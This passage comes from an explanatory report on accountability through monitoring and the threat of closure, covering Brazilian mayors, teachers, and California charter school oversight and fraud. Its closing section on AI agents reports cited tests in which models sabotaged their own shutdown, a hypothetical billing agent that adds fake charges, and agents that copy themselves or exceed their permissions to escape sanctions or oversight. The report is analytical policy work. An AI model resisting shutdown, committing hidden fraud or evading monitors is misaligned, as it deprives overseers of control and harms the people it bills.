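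Ferraz and Finan studied mayors who could stand again after their first term but not after their second. They therefore could not compare politicians in the same term, as Alt and colleagues did, and had to rule out other explanations for the difference between first-term and second-term mayors.

- **Different towns.** Towns that re-elect their mayors may simply tolerate more corruption. Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the mayor had barely won re-election in 2000 with towns where the mayor had barely lost. The result held.
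- **Different mayors.** Re-elected mayors may be more able politicians, and so better at stealing. When Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, the result didn't change.
- **Practice.** Mayors may learn how to steal over time. The result also held between first- and second-term mayors with equal political experience, although Ferraz and Finan accept that they can't fully reject this explanation.

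If voters removed the most corrupt mayors, the second-term group would probably have been more honest to begin with, and the 27 percent would understate how much the threat of dismissal restrains a mayor.

The threat also seems to change only conduct that voters can notice. Ferraz and Finan found no similar difference between first- and second-term mayors in violations that were hard to see without an audit, which fits the no-shirking condition.

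Another result is harder to reconcile with that condition. In towns without local media, the share of money misused was 9 percentage points lower under first-term mayors than under second-term mayors. Where there were local media or a public prosecutor, the difference was small. More information should have strengthened voters' threat and widened the difference. The most likely explanation is that journalists and prosecutors restrain mayors in both terms, since a mayor who can't stand again can still go to prison. That would leave less misuse for the prospect of an election to deter.

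This explanation fits a later study of the audit lottery by Avis and colleagues, who attributed 94 percent of the fall in corruption to fear of consequences outside elections. They also used their model to predict the effects of different policies.

| Change | Predicted fall in corruption |
|---|---|
| Voters' chance of detecting corruption rises by 5 percentage points | 9% among first-term mayors, 1% among second-term mayors |
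| The value of holding office rises by as much as an average mayor steals | 3% among first-term mayors |
| Prosecution and other consequences outside elections become 5% more costly to mayors | About 20% |

Better detection by voters hardly affects mayors who will never face them again. Making office more valuable has only a small effect, which counts against the theory of rents. In Brazil, punishment at the polls was too uncertain for a more valuable office to deter much corruption. These are predictions from a model, and nobody has compared the three policies in practice.

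Diaz (2023) argues in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash* that when monitoring increases, Brazilian mayors act early to avoid punishment by voters at the next election. If so, audits can strengthen the threat of dismissal even where few mayors lose office because of them.

### Employees whose jobs become safer or less safe

Employers can observe the same agent before and after a change in job security, which is harder to do with politicians. As mentioned earlier, Ichino and Riphahn found that Italian bank employees were absent more often once they were protected against dismissal. Selection can't easily explain this increase, because if a bank dismisses its worst attenders during probation, absence should fall when probation ends.

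However, employees have also been in the job longer by the time probation ends, and may have become more comfortable about staying at home with a cold. Others may have put off a knee operation until their jobs were safe, which is a response to the threat of dismissal but isn't shirking. Absences are also easy for employers to count, and the study can't show whether the same threat made anyone more careful with work that is harder to monitor, such as a loan application.

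Consistent with this, Jacob (2013), cited by Cetemen and Dilmé, found that teachers on probation were absent less when a change in the opposite direction made them easier to dismiss. Some of that fall may be due to selection, because the teachers who were absent most may have been the ones who left.

Dee and Wyckoff (2015) studied departures and improvement separately among teachers in Washington, D.C. They compared low-rated teachers just below the line at which dismissal became a serious threat with teachers just above it. A teacher with a very poor rating will often do better the next year anyway, because her luck returns to normal. That should help teachers on both sides of the line equally, so a difference between them is better evidence of the threat's effect than improvement alone. Cetemen and Dilmé report that the threat led more low-performing teachers to leave and improved the later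 performance of those who stayed.

The threat of removal can raise performance both by improving the agents who stay and by replacing those who leave. In an invented example, a school district has 100 low-rated teachers with an average score of 240. Under threat of dismissal, 20 of them leave, with an average score of 230. The other 80 raise their average from 242.5 to 250, and the 20 replacements average 260. The overall average rises from 240 to 252. Half of this 12-point gain comes from improvement among the teachers who stayed, and half from replacing those who left.

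If the district could find only replacements who scored 230, the second half would disappear. The first half would remain, but the threat might not have caused all of it. A teacher who believes she can improve has more reason to stay than one who doesn't, so some of those who stayed might have improved without the threat, and the district would see only that they got better.

Employers who use probation also face the problem that Fearon saw for voters. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, an employer that could commit in advance would keep testing a new employee even when it was almost certain what kind of worker she was. But at that point it would rather stop testing and decide whether to keep her. An employer that can't commit therefore tests differently from the start, and the employee knows this.

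All these employers also monitored their staff to some extent. The Washington teachers on both sides of the line had ratings, so comparing them can isolate the effect of a stronger threat on teachers who were already being assessed. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the district kept the threat but stopped rating teachers. Cetemen and Dilmé cite Cai and colleagues' (2025) finding that closer monitoring of new factory workers raised their performance but could also increase turnover. Some of the apparent effect of a dismissal threat may therefore come from the monitoring that accompanied it.

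A city that wanted to know whether it could inspect its clinics less often would need a different comparison from these. It would have to keep the same threat of closure over every clinic, inspect a random subset less often, and measure care at all of them in a way that didn't affect which ones it closed.

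## Has closure kept charter schools accountable?

Closure has only partly kept charter schools accountable. Closing a bad school usually helps its pupils if they move to a better one, but in the largest study more than half did not move to a better one. There is little evidence that the threat of closure improves the schools that stay open, and renewal dates give weak protection against fraud.

### The bargain

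A charter school is a public school, often privately operated, that runs under a contract called a charter. It is exempt from many of the rules for other public schools, and families choose whether to send their children there. In return, the school must satisfy a public body called an authorizer, which can refuse to renew the charter when it expires. Smith, Zimmer and Kho (2026), in *Structuring Charter School Accountability*, count more than 8,100 charter schools in the United States, with over 3.7 million pupils. California has nearly 1,300, more than any other state.

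A charter school's funding depends on how many pupils it has, so parents can also close it by withdrawing their children, whatever the authorizer thinks of the school.

### Approving, overseeing and renewing

In California the authorizer is usually the local school district. Anyone who wants to open a charter school there submits a petition to the district, which can reject it only on a few grounds, such as an unsound teaching programme or too few signatures. A lack of staff to oversee another school is not one of those grounds.

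Most other states give authorizers more freedom at this stage. Smith and colleagues cite several studies in which authorizers' judgements of applications predicted how well the schools later performed. But other studies found that authorizers preferred familiar kinds of school and rejected a disproportionate share of applications from racial minority founders. California's approach avoids some of these problems, but it lets in more schools that the state may later need to close.

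Once a school is open, the authorizer has to oversee it. Since 2016, California law has required authorizers to name a contact person at each school, visit at least once a year, check that the school files its reports, monitor its finances, and tell the state when a charter ends or is renewed. An association of California authorizers listed 46 tasks it considered necessary for good oversight.

To pay for this work, an authorizer can charge a school up to 1 percent of its revenue, or 3 percent if it also provides a rent-free building. At about $11,000 of revenue per pupil, a 1 percent fee from a school with 300 pupils comes to $33,000 a year, which won't pay for a full-time employee. Nearly half of California's 330 authorizers have only one charter school.

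According to Smith and colleagues, state law gives authorizers no clear authority to order specific corrections, so an authorizer that finds poor teaching halfway through a contract often has to choose between revoking the charter and waiting for it to expire. Revocation is a drastic response to a weak maths programme, so most weak teaching will probably continue until the renewal date.

A charter usually comes up for renewal after five years. A 2019 California law tied renewal to the state's published measures of school performance, which include test scores, graduation, absence and suspensions. A high-performing school can get up to seven more years and a middle-performing one gets five. Under Section 47607.2 of the state's Education Code, authorizers must not renew a school that has had very low results for two years running, but Smith and colleagues report that a low-performing school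 may still receive up to two years.

Few schools are at risk under these rules. Of the 1,159 charter schools with performance data in 2025, the state rated 57 as low-performing, 917 as middle-performing and 185 as high-performing. The law has also had little time to work. The legislature extended many charters while the new measures came into use, so about three-quarters of the state's charter schools come up for renewal between late 2024 and 2027.

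### Frauds of about $580 million

Two recent fraud cases in California involved about $580 million of misused public money. Both concerned programmes that Smith and colleagues call non-classroom-based, meaning at least a fifth of the teaching takes place outside a classroom.

A 1 percent fee on all the state's charter schools would raise about $80 million a year, so the two frauds cost as much as seven years of oversight. Doubling the fee would pay for itself if it prevented losses of this size once every seven years, though whether it would is uncertain.

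Academic results are a poor way to detect theft. A school that claims funding for 500 pupils who don't exist, at $11,000 each, gains $5.5 million a year. These pupils take no tests, so they don't change the school's average score, although many missing tests might raise questions. If the fraud starts just after a renewal, the school can collect $27.5 million before the next one five years later. Closing the school then would end the fraud but not recover the money.

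The required annual visit is little help either. An inspector who finds an ordinary school half empty knows something is wrong, but empty rooms are normal in a school whose pupils learn at home.

The authorizer may also benefit from the inflated numbers, since its fee in this example would rise by $55,000 a year. Smith and colleagues found that two small districts, Oro Grande and Acton-Agua Dulce, were among the five with the most non-classroom-based schools, and suggest that the fees may have encouraged them to approve schools for pupils who lived elsewhere. Closing such a school would cost the district its fee. But when a charter school draws pupils from the district's own area, closing it would send some of them, and their funding, back to the district.

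The legislature responded to the first fraud by banning new non-classroom-based schools in 2019. The ban expired at the start of 2026. In 2025 the legislature considered two bills on financial oversight. It postponed the one teachers' unions supported and passed the one charter supporters preferred, which Governor Newsom vetoed as unworkable. In January 2026 he proposed stricter audits for all public schools. Smith and colleagues warn that audits examine money a school has already spent, and recommend clarifying authorizers' role in checking enrolment figures.

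These cases show that a school can gain far more from fraud than it is likely to lose by closing, especially when nobody counts the pupils. They can't rule out that the threat of closure deters some fraud, because prevented fraud leaves no record.

### Who closes charter schools?

Charter schools close fairly often, but authorizers seldom close them for poor teaching. More than a quarter of charter schools nationally close within five years of opening, according to the Network for Public Education, an advocacy group critical of charter schools. Smith and colleagues put the figure for California at 24 percent.

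The Network attributed 47 percent of school closures between 2022 and 2024 to low enrolment, 22 percent to fraud or mismanagement, 14 percent to poor academic performance and 10 percent to other financial problems. If the same shares applied to new schools, about 14 in 100 would close within five years for lack of pupils or money, and only 3 or 4 for poor academic performance.

Fraud and mismanagement had accounted for only 13 percent of closures between 1999 and 2022, according to the California School Boards Association's summary of the Network's work, *New report details reasons for charter school closures, recommendations for improvement*. The increase could mean that fraud became more common, or that authorizers and journalists got better at finding it.

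Authorizers nearly always renew charters that come up for renewal. In *How Do Charter Authorizers Choose Schools*, Bross and Harris cite studies that found a renewal rate of 93 percent. The Colorado Department of Education reports that all 45 charter schools up for renewal in 2023–24 were renewed.

A high renewal rate is hard to interpret. If the threat of closure worked perfectly, every school would deserve renewal. But the rate could also be high because weak schools closed before their charters expired, or because authorizers renewed weak schools when families had few alternatives.

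Education Week (2004) reported on a study of individual decisions about charter schools, in which about 16 percent of the high-stakes decisions ended a school's contract. The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen cases in detail and found only one school that stayed open despite signs of poor performance. Four others closed even though the evidence for closure was unclear. Questionable closures were therefore at least as much of a problem in that sample as leniency, but the sample is too small and old to show how authorizers behave now.

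Closures by authorizers and closures for lack of pupils are also less distinct than they appear in the figures. According to *Charter Renewal, Expansion & Closure*, by the National Association of Charter School Authorizers (NACSA), authorizers with strong records warn a failing school years ahead and would rather persuade its board to give up the charter than begin a formal closure. A school that gives up its charter this way may appear to have closed voluntarily. A public warning can also frighten parents away, so that the school runs out of pupils before the authorizer has to decide.

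Authorizers may therefore have caused some of the closures for low enrolment. Others may have nothing to do with the quality of teaching, since a good school can fail because it opened in the wrong neighbourhood or couldn't find a building.

### What happens to the pupils

Closing a school ends the harm it does, but its pupils then have to move to another school. The strongest evidence on how they fare comes from Ohio, where a law requires charter schools to close if they fall below a fixed performance standard. *Charter school closure and student achievement* (Carlson and Lavertu, 2016) compares pupils at schools just below the standard with pupils at schools just above it.

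Pupils at the schools that had to close eventually gained about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in reading and maths. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to somewhere between about the 58th and 62nd. The result applies most directly to schools near the cutoff for closure.

A broader Ohio study covered 198 urban schools, both charter and district, that closed between 2006 and 2012. Three years after their schools closed, charter pupils had gained the equivalent of 46 extra days of learning in maths, with no significant change in reading, the Washington Examiner reported in *Urban school closures help students academically*. Among those who had moved to better schools, Carlson and Lavertu found gains of 88 days in maths and 58 in reading in *School Closures and Student Achievement*.

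These figures leave out the pupils already at the schools that took in the displaced pupils. Kirshner and Gaertner (2015) point out in *Review of School Closures and Student Achievement* that overall progress at those schools slowed in the year the displaced pupils arrived. Closure may therefore have helped the displaced pupils partly to the detriment of other pupils, at least for a while.

Slightly less than half of the pupils displaced when low-performing schools closed ended up in better schools, according to *Lights Off* (2017), a national study by CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University. Charter pupils were somewhat more likely than others to do so. The study examined 1,522 closed schools in 26 states, including 318 charter schools. It counted a school as low-performing if its average scores in both reading and maths were in the bottom fifth of the state for two years running.

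To estimate the effect of closure, CREDO matched each displaced pupil with similar pupils whose low-performing school stayed open. Displaced pupils who moved to better schools tended to make more progress than their matches, and those who moved to equal or worse schools made less. Part of this difference may come from the families, because parents who find a better school may also help more with homework. Gaertner and Kirshner, in *NEPC Review*, doubt whether the matching was good enough to support separate conclusions about charter pupils.

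The effect of closing a school depends heavily on the alternatives available to its pupils, as two cities in Louisiana show. *Extreme Measures* (Bross, Harris and Liu, 2016) studied 26 schools in New Orleans and 5 in Baton Rouge that closed or passed to a new operator between 2008 and 2014. It compared their pupils with similar pupils at other weak schools in the same city.

After school closures in New Orleans, elementary school maths scores rose by 13 percentile points. In Baton Rouge, where all five closed schools were high schools, maths scores fell by 11 percentile points and the graduation rate fell by 10 percentage points. New Orleans more consistently closed the schools where pupils made the least progress, and found them better schools to attend. Baton Rouge sometimes closed schools that were not its worst, and its pupils ended up in weaker ones.

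Age probably explains part of the contrast, because changing schools seems to disrupt teenagers more. But even among high schools, New Orleans had better results than Baton Rouge. With only five schools in Baton Rouge, it is hard to tell which difference between the cities mattered most.

An authorizer can also replace a school's operator without closing the school. In a takeover, another organisation gets the building and its pupils, so the old operator loses its contract but the children don't have to move. *The Effects of Performance-Based School Closure and Charter Takeover on Student Performance* (Bross, Harris and Liu, 2016) reports that results tended to be better when pupils stayed in the same school, and when a school closed gradually by admitting no new pupils. But takeovers require good operators who want the job, and authorizers that invite proposals often receive few strong ones.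 New Orleans was unusual in having many applicants.

Only 4 of the 31 cases were transfers from one charter operator to another, and 13 were district schools that became charter schools. The study is therefore better evidence about replacing bad schools than about how charter contracts affect the schools that hold them.

### Did the threat improve the schools that stayed open?

None of these studies of pupils measures deterrence. Bross and colleagues estimate that closures and takeovers produced 25 to 40 percent of the improvement in New Orleans schools after Hurricane Katrina. They assumed that the policy put no pressure on schools that avoided intervention. If the threat also made those schools improve, the true share is higher, but their method can't show whether it did.

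Baude, Casey and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolution of Charter School Quality*, followed charter schools in Texas from 2001 to 2011. At first the schools varied widely in quality and were worse on average than district schools. The charter sector then improved because weak schools closed, new schools were better than earlier ones, and existing schools got better.

The threat of closure should lead existing schools to improve. But young schools also learn from experience, and they have to compete for pupils even if no authorizer would close them. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

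Other evidence points more towards selection. A 2013 CREDO study of 16 states found that charter schools had become more effective on average, largely because poor ones closed, according to Education Next's *The Evolution of the Charter School Market*. CREDO's 2017 report cites earlier research that found charter schools that started badly were very unlikely to improve. If that is right, the threat of closure does little to improve the weakest schools, perhaps because their staff don't know how to do better.

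The schools in the 2017 study that eventually closed had also been getting worse for three years, and had been losing pupils. This doesn't prove that the threat of closure failed, because schools that responded to it would have stayed open and so wouldn't be in this group. Decline may also lead the better teachers and more determined parents to leave, which makes a school decline further.

A better test would compare schools just above and just below the performance level at which closure becomes a serious risk, then follow the schools that stayed open. Dee and Wyckoff made a similar comparison for teachers in Washington, D.C. Automatic closure laws would make this test possible for charter schools because they set the threshold in advance.

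### Closing schools by rule

An automatic closure law requires a charter school to close if its performance falls below a set standard, unless there are special circumstances. The law commits authorizers to closure by removing most of their freedom to spare a school after parents fill a public meeting to defend it. CREDO concludes that written terms are not always enough, and that authorizers must also be willing to enforce them.

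New Orleans tried a different way to reduce local pressure. After Hurricane Katrina, a state board with only one member representing either New Orleans or Baton Rouge made most of the city's closure decisions, and Bross and colleagues expected this to make it easier to close schools on performance alone. According to Brookings' *Education System After Hurricane Katrina* (2025), the local school board later regained the power to authorize charter schools, within limits set by state law. The district has still been willing to close some charter schools. KPBS (2019) quoted a district official as saying "We have to hold the line somewhere" in a report on Medard H. Nelson Charter School, which had received an F from the state four years in a row.

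A fixed rule closes every school that fails its measure, including some good ones. For example, pupils at one school might arrive with an average score of 30 and leave with 38, while pupils at another arrive with 60 and leave with 55. A law that closes schools with scores below 40 will close the first school, although its pupils are learning more. Schools in poor neighbourhoods are most exposed to this error.

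Kingsbury, Bradley-Dorsey and Maranto (2021) studied whether such laws fall harder on Black founders and pupils in *Charter School Closing Inequities*. They collected 925 successful applications from 24 states, searched online for each founder's race, and used national records to see which schools had closed. They later published updated figures in *Does Charter “Accountability” Erode Charter Leader Diversity?* (Education Next).

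| Schools | Share closed under an automatic closure law | Share closed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Black founder | 53.2% | 18.9% |
| Other founder | 20.4% | 11.5% |
| Mostly Black pupils | 38.5% | 23.5% |
| Other pupils | 14.6% | 26.2% |

Under automatic closure laws, schools with Black founders were more than twice as likely to close as other schools, and so were schools with mostly Black pupils. Without such a law, schools with Black founders were still more likely to close, but by a smaller margin, and schools with mostly Black pupils were slightly less likely to close than others.

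The researchers don't claim that the laws caused these differences, and the last row of the table supports their caution. Schools without a Black majority closed much less often where an automatic closure law applied, and a law that closes schools is unlikely to have kept them open directly. States with these laws must differ in other ways, perhaps by screening applications more strictly.

The national records also don't give the reason for each closure, so some of these schools may have closed for lack of pupils. The figures for founders rest on few cases, since only 45 schools with Black founders in the working paper operated under automatic closure laws, and 23 of them closed. Kingsbury and colleagues couldn't tell which schools belonged to larger management organisations. These organisations may be better at dealing with regulators, and Black founders join them less often. When the researchers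 tried to separate the effects of founders' and pupils' race under automatic closure laws, the results became less clear.

Supporters of automatic closure, including NACSA, reply that leaving children in a failing school harms them too. The Ohio gains came from an automatic closure law. CREDO found that the quality of the new school mattered especially for Black and Hispanic pupils, so they may gain most when closure moves them to a better school.

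Discretion also leaves room for bias. Among the lowest-performing schools in the CREDO study, both charter and district, those with more Black and Hispanic pupils were more likely to close than others with similar results. A rule that treats schools with the same results the same way could reduce that bias, provided the results measure what each school contributes.

The Center for Education Reform, which favours more choice for parents, objects that automatic closure may remove a school that offers something neighbouring schools lack, and may discourage schools from taking the pupils who are hardest to teach. The Center would leave the decision to families. Parents can see whether a child is safe and happy, which test scores don't measure, but they can't easily tell whether a school is reporting pupils who don't exist.

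One compromise is to decide closures only on pupils' progress. In the example above, this would keep open the school that raises scores from 30 to 38. The researchers who proposed it in Education Next accept that it might still punish schools whose pupils have social and emotional difficulties, because those pupils tend to progress more slowly.

### Two years or fifteen?

The length of a contract determines how often a school faces the threat of closure. Five years is the norm, but terms vary widely. Texas charters come up for renewal after five years and then every ten, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Charter School Renewals*. Indiana authorizers can grant fifteen-year contracts.

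Longer charters make it easier for schools to borrow, because a lender has good reason to worry about a school that may not exist in three years. In *Indianapolis grants "excellent" charter school networks 15-year terms* (Axios, 2023), the chief executive of an Indianapolis network that wanted to buy a building it had been renting said a fifteen-year charter would bring better financing options.

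But closure is a weak threat when renewal is far off. Suppose an operator would lose 100 if its school were closed at renewal, and its discount factor is 0.9, like the clinic contractor's. Just after a renewal, that loss has a present value of 81 under a two-year contract, 59 under a five-year one and only 21 under a fifteen-year one. A school that starts to fail at a random point in its contract will also go on failing for an average of two and a half years before renewal if the contract is for five years, and seven and a half if it is for fifteen.

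Some authorizers use short contracts as a kind of probation. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Renewal Term Guidelines and Dissolution* gives a three-year renewal to a school that meets 50 to 59 percent of its targets, usually on probation, and recommends non-renewal below 50 percent. A short renewal gives the authorizer an option between full renewal and closure, but the school may find it harder to borrow or recruit teachers while its future is in doubt.

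In 2026 NACSA studied renewal practices in Colorado, Florida, Indiana and Michigan because authorizers were increasingly departing from the five-year norm with little evidence to guide them. It notes that there is little research on whether short contracts improve schools, or whether long ones create gaps in accountability that monitoring can't fill. Comparing schools on short and long contracts wouldn't answer either question, because authorizers tend to give short contracts to schools that are already weak. A fairer test would compare schools just above and just below a cut-off such as Milwaukee's 60 percent.

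## Can either method hold an AI agent to account?

Both methods can hold the people and companies behind an AI agent to account. Monitoring can also restrain the agent itself, if someone can check its work in time. The threat of closure is much less likely to deter the agent, because it may have nothing to lose, may carry on as a copy, or may never consider the threat.

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Suppose the clinic's contractor uses one to book appointments and bill the city, and instructs it to keep revenue up. To do so, it adds a few imaginary consultations to each bill. The contractor didn't ask for the fraud and doesn't know about it, so the city now faces hidden action by an agent of its agent.

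### Does it have anything to lose?

A human contractor fears closure because they would lose the rent they earn. An AI agent earns nothing, so any stake it has must come from its goal, which it can't pursue once someone shuts it down. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that having a goal is enough for incentives to work, even if the agent isn't conscious and doesn't feel fear. They reason that AI agents already change course when a tool is missing or slow, so they should also change course when the law penalizes an action.

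In tests that Arbel and colleagues cite, some models sabotaged their own shutdown, more often when told they were the only copy and would never run again. An agent that behaves like this is harder to shut down, because the more it stands to lose, the more reason it has to hide evidence or disable the off switch. An agent that accepts shutdown calmly is easy to stop, but the threat of shutdown can't deter it.

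Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), partly because models that avoid shutdown are a safety risk. If the promise reassures a model, the model has less to lose from closure. That makes it easier to shut down, but also harder to deter with the threat of closure.

Many AI agents also have no future to lose. If the contractor starts a new billing agent every morning and ends it every evening, each agent is in its last period. Closure at the end of the month would matter to an agent only if its goal included what later agents achieve.

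The agent must also expect the sanction. A contractor remembers past inspections and hears when the city closes a neighbour's clinic, but an AI agent without a memory of earlier tasks has only the information from its training, its instructions and whatever it looks up. The contractor could put the penalty for fraud in the instructions, but it could just as easily tell the agent to bill honestly. Mentioning the penalty helps only if the agent would ignore the plain instruction but respond to the threat.

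Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested threats and promised tips in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025). Neither generally had a significant effect on how well language models answered sets of difficult questions, although accuracy on individual questions could rise or fall unpredictably. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because a threat can't help a model solve a physics problem beyond its ability, but a billing agent can choose not to commit fraud. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which models adapt their behaviour as the legal consequences change. This tests deterrence more directly, although a model loses nothing when it receives a simulated fine.

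### Which one would the city close?

Arbel and colleagues open with an imagined case set in 2030. A man asks an AI assistant to speed up his home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself and consults AI agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

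To punish a person or company for an AI agent's act, a court has to trace the act to whoever was responsible for the agent. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity. To deter the AI agents themselves, the court also needs "thick" identity, which means knowing which of them share a goal and so count as one agent.

They explain the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither, so a sanction works only if it reaches everyone who shares the goal. Anna may confess to Betty's crimes, or pass her savings to Betty before a court can seize them.

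How much a copy of the billing agent loses by being closed also depends on its goal. If it wants the clinic's revenue to be high, closing it barely sets back that goal, because any surviving copy can pursue it. If it wants to be the one that raises the revenue, closing it ends any chance of that. The city can't easily tell which goal the agent has, because agents with either goal may behave identically until someone threatens to close one.

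In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) draw on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. This would be most useful for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

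To be held to account, an AI agent would need a stable identity through which others can find it and impose consequences, which Leibo and colleagues call an address. Unlike a ship, an agent might copy its software, move its money and resume work under new credentials, much as phoenix companies do. A court that arrested the agent would then hold only the version left behind.

### Corporations run by AI agents

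Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to solve both identity problems. Humans own an A-corp and must disclose their ownership, but AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its AI managers hold a secret digital key, and anything they do with the key legally counts as the corporation's act.

The managers can also issue limited permissions. One copy of the billing agent might be allowed to read appointment records but not spend money, while another could spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check these permissions against a public registry. The corporation could not blame a rogue copy, because the law would recognise only the corporation, not its individual copies.

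Arbel and colleagues argue that the corporation has a stake because an AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and can't run at all without computing power. They call this the resource constraint thesis. If the corporation holds these resources, a court that awards damages against it makes the agent's goal harder to reach. The managers then have a reason to obey the law even if they don't care about it.

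The AI agents running a corporation also have a reason to choose their colleagues carefully, because an agent with a different goal could spend the corporation's money on that goal. They would share the key only with agents they trusted and give the rest narrow permissions. Corporations whose agents chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Over time, each surviving corporation should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and courts would not have to work out how many AI agents were inside it.

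An agent could no longer escape easily by copying itself. A copy inside the corporation would share its funds and liabilities, while one outside would start with no money, and companies that sell computing power would prefer customers they could sue. Setting up another corporation would require registration fees and capital. Arbel and colleagues accept that some sellers would still deal with unregistered agents, because the sellers were breaking the law themselves or preferred not to ask. The researchers therefore expect the law eventually to require AI agents that act in public to use a registered corporation, and to require businesses to check that they do.

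The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make crime easier to trace, since every act would lead back to a named owner. Under their proposal, owners would keep limited liability, so an owner would normally lose only what it had invested. Courts could still pursue owners who underfunded the corporation, used it to hide fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

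The proposal gives AI agents something to lose, but often too little to deter fraud. An A-corp with assets of 30 expects to lose 12 from a fraud with a 40 percent chance of discovery, so it would still commit one worth 40. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, and a minimum capital requirement would again keep out small operators.

Competition between A-corps might not favour honest ones either. It removes corporations that lose money, and fraud loses money only if somebody discovers it. An A-corp that bills for imaginary patients without being caught will have more computing power next year than an honest rival. The proposal therefore depends on monitoring to detect misconduct, as does the threat of closing clinics.

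It also assumes that AI managers will look after their resources, and early experience is mixed. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for profit. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These experiments date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. The failures look like poor judgement rather than slacking, so a threat to close the shop would probably not have prevented them.

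Finally, the resource constraint is weak for an AI agent that doesn't need to buy computing power. An agent running on its owner's machines, or on machines it has broken into, can keep operating without a registered corporation.

### Should the owner pay instead?

Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause harm. The city could take this approach without any new kind of corporation by treating every false bill as the contractor's. The contractor has a stake of 111 whatever the AI agent's goal is.

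The contractor also has more control over the AI agent than an employer has over an employee. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, cut off its access to patient records, test it on thousands of invented patients or replace it overnight. If the city holds the contractor responsible, the contractor has a reason to do these things.

Arbel and colleagues object that holding only the owners of AI agents liable would be like holding only Walmart liable when an employee commits murder. Walmart usually can't foresee the crime, while the employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to commit it. Owners of AI agents may take reasonable care and still fail to predict what the agents do, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Some owners will also be dead, abroad or unable to pay.

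This is a good argument for having a second sanction available, but it doesn't show that the sanction would work on an AI agent. It also leaves out the owner's choice of how to use the agent. A contractor that can't predict its billing agent can have the bills checked before they go out, or not use the agent for billing. Making the contractor pay for all the harm, however careful it was, gives it a reason to consider both options. It has less reason to ask whether the job suits an AI agent if it pays only when it was careless.

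Sanctions on owners still require someone to identify the owner. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that existing technical standards can establish that an AI agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or organisation, with software that checks the agent's acts against legal rules as it works and can revoke the agent's authority. They list testing the design in practice among the open questions.

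Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and made misleading statements about safety. The suit seeks to hold the developer responsible, so it doesn't depend on whether the AI agents could have been deterred.

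### Human oversight at machine speed

Direct monitoring doesn't require knowing what an AI agent values, but people can't always keep up with the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents can act far faster and on a larger scale than human supervisors, often alongside other AI agents, and that nobody fully understands how they reach decisions. Close supervision is also expensive, and it removes much of the benefit of an agent that works on its own.

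Suppose AI agents handle 50,000 bills a day for a group of clinics, and a reviewer can check 480 of them at random, or about 1 percent. If one bill in a hundred is false, the reviewer has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one that day. If the agents instead make a single disastrous payment, the reviewer has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Random checks are therefore good at revealing a pattern of misconduct but poor at preventing a single harmful act. Preventing such an act requires a limit, such as human approval for payments above a certain amount.

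Emergency controls have similar gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that someone must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult when an AI agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but it can't recover money that has left the country or an email that someone has read.

The European Union's AI Act relies on controls of this kind. It requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them safely. Many AI agents may not count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that organisations using a system must assign competent people to oversee it and suspend its use if certain risks arise, but need not adopt every oversight measure the provider specifies. After a delay, these high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 or August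 2028, depending on the system.

### Deciding when to look twice

A principal can spend less on monitoring by making a cheap check first and a thorough one only when the first result justifies it. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study this approach for companies that buy text or computer code from an AI provider. The agent in their analysis is the provider, which may secretly use a cheaper AI model than the customer expects.

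The contract specifies which results of the cheap check lead to a thorough one, and how much the customer pays after each result. The provider then chooses the model that earns it the most after computing costs. As in the earlier models, the customer can't impose fines.

In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 more to run than a useless one and produces work worth 2 to the customer. The cheap check reveals nothing, but a thorough check, which costs 1, shows which model the provider used. To get good work, the customer has to pay 1 for the thorough check and 1 to the provider, so monitoring uses up the whole gain from delegating.

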